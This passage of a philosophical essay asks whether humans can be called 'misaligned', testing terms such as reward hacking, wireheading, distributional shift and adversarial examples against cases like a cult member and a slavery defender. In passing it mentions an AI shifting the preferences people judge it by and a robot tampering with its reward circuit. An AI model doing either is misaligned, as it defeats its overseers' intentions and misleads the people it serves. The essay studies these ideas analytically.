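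A commenter asked how a person's values could be wrong about such a case if human values are themselves the ground truth, the correct answers against which errors are judged. An image classifier's errors are judged against answers that people supply. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes people who think they have trained a machine to recognise birds, when it has learned a strange category that includes obvious non-birds and leaves out obvious birds. The machine is wrong because people know what birds are.

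In the same discussion, Christiano accepted that people behave badly in some situations "from the perspective of our endorsed idealizations". This answers the commenter's question by making a person's idealised judgement the thing humans are misaligned with, but the difficulties of choosing an idealisation remain. Christiano then asked what else there was to the analogy with software, since the remedies for human failures seemed quite different from those for software. Dai replied that the analogy should make us trust people much less and expect the problem to be much harder. This reply is about how often people go wrong, and it could be true on several views of what going wrong is.

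Dai told the commenter that our values may give more or less random answers in very unfamiliar situations, and that it doesn't seem right to treat random answers as what someone really values. The commenter objected that if "arbitrary" means having no further reason, then everything we value for its own sake is arbitrary. Dai answered that some values still seem less arbitrary than others. For example, values we learned as children about familiar situations, or values with a deep philosophical justification, seem less arbitrary than a value someone has because a cosmic ray hit her brain.

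The cosmic ray example doesn't quite support his point. Suppose the ray gave a man a love of the cello, and he played happily with his friends for forty years. He would have no more reason to give it up than the farmer has to stop loving rain. If the ray had instead made him want to hurt his sister, he would have good reason to resist, because he cares about her. Both values have the same origin, so the difference lies in how each fits with the rest of what he cares about.

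This suggests a better account of what is wrong with random answers. If the player would switch off the game when asked before lunch but not after, and she sees no relevant difference, her answer doesn't express anything she cares about. The commenter expected to be indifferent between two completely alien situations, but that is different from having no view about them. An indifferent player would be content to toss a coin, whereas a player with no view might want to think first.

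Dai hoped that we could use philosophical reasoning to work out how to extend the values that make most sense, or whether there is an objective morality to consult. Another commenter trusted reasoning less than instinct. If someone's grand theory of society implies that he should kill a whole class of people, his gut feeling that this is wrong may be the only thing that stops him. Dai came to think that instinct and reasoning should each check the other. This is sensible, but a conflict between them shows only that something has gone wrong, not which of them is wrong.

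### Can we recognise our own faults?

A later commenter thought Dai's problem was either already solved or hopeless. If we can recognise the situations in which our values go wrong, as many people recognise that they are addicted to social media, then what we do in those situations is already wrong by our complete values, and an accurate AI understanding of us would include that fact. If we could never recognise those situations, nobody could do anything about them.

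Suppose a man joins a cult at 20 and gives its leader his savings. His sister sees through the leader at once, but he doesn't until he is 40, when he bitterly regrets what he did. The commenter's argument requires a yes or no answer to whether "we" can recognise the fault, but he couldn't at 20, he could at 40, and his sister could all along. An AI with a perfect model of him at 20 might help him transfer the money. We can say that the cult was already contrary to his complete values, but then we are judging him at 20 by a conclusion he reached only later. That is Christiano's answer again, and it doesn't show that the young man was safe.

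But regret doesn't always reveal what people already valued. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, gives a similar warning about AI. Unless we specify what people intended before we see the result, we can call almost any harmful result "unintended". He imagines that an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. Given what people knew and wanted then, we might reasonably call that AI aligned. If transformers later did severe harm, someone who judged only by consequences would have to say that the AI had been misaligned all along. Großmann recommends judging alignment as courts judge negligence, by a standard fixed in advance.

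We can apply his advice to the cult. The young man wanted a real prophet and the cult leader had faked his miracles, so the young man was wrong by a standard he already held. Fred was wrong in the same way when he asked for the box without the diamond. If the young man had instead joined an honest monastery at 20 and sneered at it at 40 because he had become a banker, we would have no reason to take the banker's side.

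The same caution applies to later approval. Großmann uses the term "performative target shift" for cases where an AI changes the preferences by which people will judge it. Someone who has talked mostly to a chatbot for ten years may see nothing wrong with having no friends, but that doesn't prove she was wrong to dread it ten years earlier.

Another person's ability to see the fault doesn't settle the matter either. If the man's sister objects that the leader is cheating him, she is appealing to something he cares about. But he may reasonably ignore her if she objects that all religion is a waste of time, because she is then appealing to her own concerns rather than his.

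The other half of the argument is also too hasty. People who can't tell poisonous mushrooms from edible ones can still avoid eating wild mushrooms. Dai proposed a precaution of this kind, in which an AI would ultimately answer to idealised versions of people who lived in familiar surroundings and were safe from manipulation. One reply was that people in a strange situation may understand it better than people considering it from a distance. Dai also recognised that a very cautious AI might be paralysed, or make many poor decisions because they seemed safe. Precautions can have drawbacks, but we can take them without identifying every fault beforehand.

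That leaves faults that nobody could ever recognise, however much they learned or reflected. A moral realist can believe in such faults, but someone who thinks idealised judgement is the only standard can't, because on that view a fault is just something idealised judgement would recognise as one.

### Four borrowed terms

Comparing humans to software brings in several technical terms that assume different things. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) lists robustness, which includes coping with adversaries and unusual situations, separately from alignment. This separation is useful when we apply the terms to people, because a system can be fragile even if nobody intended anything for it.

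**Distributional shift** is a change between the situations a system learned from and those it now faces. We can establish that one has happened without appealing to an intention or a standard. For example, we could show that life on a social network differs from life in a small band without deciding whether anyone in either is doing badly. Calling the result a failure does require a standard, but nobody has to have intended it. The insects that laid their eggs on solar panels failed by such a standard, because the eggs died. The player with the computer game has clearly undergone a shift too, but we lack a standard for calling the result a failure.

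An **adversarial example** is an input that someone has designed or searched for so that a system gives a wrong answer. The attacker usually intends to fool the system, but nobody need have intended the system to do anything. A cuckoo's egg that looks like a warbler's can fool the warbler into raising a chick that isn't hers, which we can call a mistake by the standard of what her egg recognition was selected for. Dai suggested that many ineffective charities similarly exploit the part of the brain that estimates how much good we are doing. If a donor wanted to help and the charity wastes her money, she has made a mistake by her own standard.

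The term "misaligned" is harder to apply to what a person wants in the first place. A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that training software to resist adversarial examples requires correct labels, and that asking people for those labels would be alarming if human values had adversarial examples too. People can correct a bird classifier because their judgment is separate from it. When they label their own values, the errors they are looking for may also affect their labels.

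**Reward hacking** does need an intention, because it means getting a high score in a way that defeats what the score was meant to achieve. People can hack rewards they have set for themselves. A man who decides to walk 10,000 steps a day for his health, and then shakes his phone on the sofa until it has counted them, has defeated his own intention. A couple who use contraception have not defeated anyone's intention, unless a creator meant sex to lead to children. Calling contraception "reward hacking" is then a metaphor, and it implies a designer who may not exist.

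Byrnes's account helps explain why the metaphor of human misalignment is tempting. He distinguishes outer alignment, the match between the designer's intentions and the reward function, from inner alignment, the match between the reward function and what the system has learned to expect reward from. Inner alignment doesn't require a designer, so we can ask whether a woman correctly predicts which meals will taste good, or whether a hunger striker's plans match what her brain rewards. There may be a real gap in either case, though it isn't necessarily a fault.

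**Wireheading**, named after the wires in brain-stimulation experiments on animals, means stimulating the reward signal directly instead of getting the things that normally produce it. To recognise it, we need to know what the signal normally responds to, which is a fact about the brain and doesn't depend on anyone's intention. But we need a standard to call it a failure. A robot that tampers with its reward circuit fails by its designer's standard. If a person cared only about pleasure, using a device that produced it wouldn't be a failure by her own standard, because she would get exactly what she wanted.

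### What the verdicts are worth

Three cases show how much a judgment of misalignment depends on what the person is supposed to be aligned with. The first is a couple who choose to have no children. The second is a woman who would accept a device that gave her artificial bliss for the rest of her life and couldn't be removed. The third is a plantation owner in 1800 who is a committed defender of slavery.

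| Measured against | Childless couple | Woman offered bliss | Defender of slavery | Reason to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | Fall short | Falls short if young, hardly if old | May do very well | None, unless they want descendants |
| A creator's purpose | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose | Depends on the purpose, which both sides claimed to know | Only if something gives the purpose authority |
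| Idealised judgement | No mistake if they would still choose it | Depends on how we inform her | Mistaken if his defence relies on falsehoods | Strong where the verdict is clear |
| No outside standard | No mistake unless it defeats something else they value | The same | The same | Only what they already care about |

Fitness is the easiest standard to apply, but it gives us the weakest reasons to care about the result. If the planter has a dozen surviving children, he counts as a success and does better than the couple. Anyone who means "humans are misaligned" as a criticism should therefore hesitate to measure alignment by fitness.

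A creator's purpose could count against any of the three, although a creator who wanted contented creatures might welcome the device. But Byrnes quotes a thought experiment by the blogger Scott Alexander in which aliens tell us that they created us and made a mistake, because they meant us to eat our children. They offer to insert the missing gene. If they can prove their story, we are misaligned with our makers in exactly the sense that Byrnes uses for AI, yet nobody would have a reason to accept the gene. The couple could likewise tell a creator who wanted them to have children that this gave them no reason to have any.

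In the planter's case, people also disagreed about what the creator wanted. Defenders of slavery and abolitionists both quoted the Bible.

Idealised judgement gives the couple a reason to reconsider if they have made a mistake they would care about. For example, they might want children but wrongly believe they would pass on a fatal disease. If they know the facts and prefer their life as it is, they have nothing to correct by this standard.

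It helps the woman offered bliss much less. Trying the device is the most accurate way to learn what it is like, but a week of bliss may leave her unable to want anything else. The experience might then replace the judgement it was meant to inform, as the novel that turned altruists into egoists did. If she only hears a description, she keeps her present concerns but doesn't fully know what she is refusing. I think she should decide by her present concerns, because the device would make almost anyone approve of it, whatever they valued before, so her approval afterwards would be poor evidence of what she values. She should also ask whether the device causes pleasure or only a craving for more, since people can want something without liking it.

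She can have a strong reason to refuse even without an outside standard. If she has promised to look after her brother, the device will keep her from doing something she cares about. If she has no such ties and values only her own pleasure, neither Mackie nor Street could tell her that she was making a mistake by accepting, though her friends might still try to talk her out of it.

The planter is the hardest case. Values have changed since his time, but people in 1800 could already see his fault, so Großmann's warning about hindsight doesn't apply to our judgment of him. In the French colony that became Haiti, enslaved people had rebelled in 1791 and won their freedom, and British and American abolitionists had been publishing their arguments for decades. If the planter believes that the people he owns are content, he could find out that he is wrong by the standards of his time, and even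 by his own standards. He then has a reason to change that doesn't depend on what anyone will think in 2026.

If he knows they are miserable and nothing he values counts against keeping them, he is like Caligula, and his idealised judgement gives him no reason to stop.

The planter is certainly misaligned with the people he enslaves, and saying so avoids these disputes because the enslaved people are real and their wishes are not in doubt. But a woman who escapes from his plantation is misaligned with him too, because she is defeating what he wants. The conflict between their aims is therefore not enough to show that he is in the wrong and she isn't.
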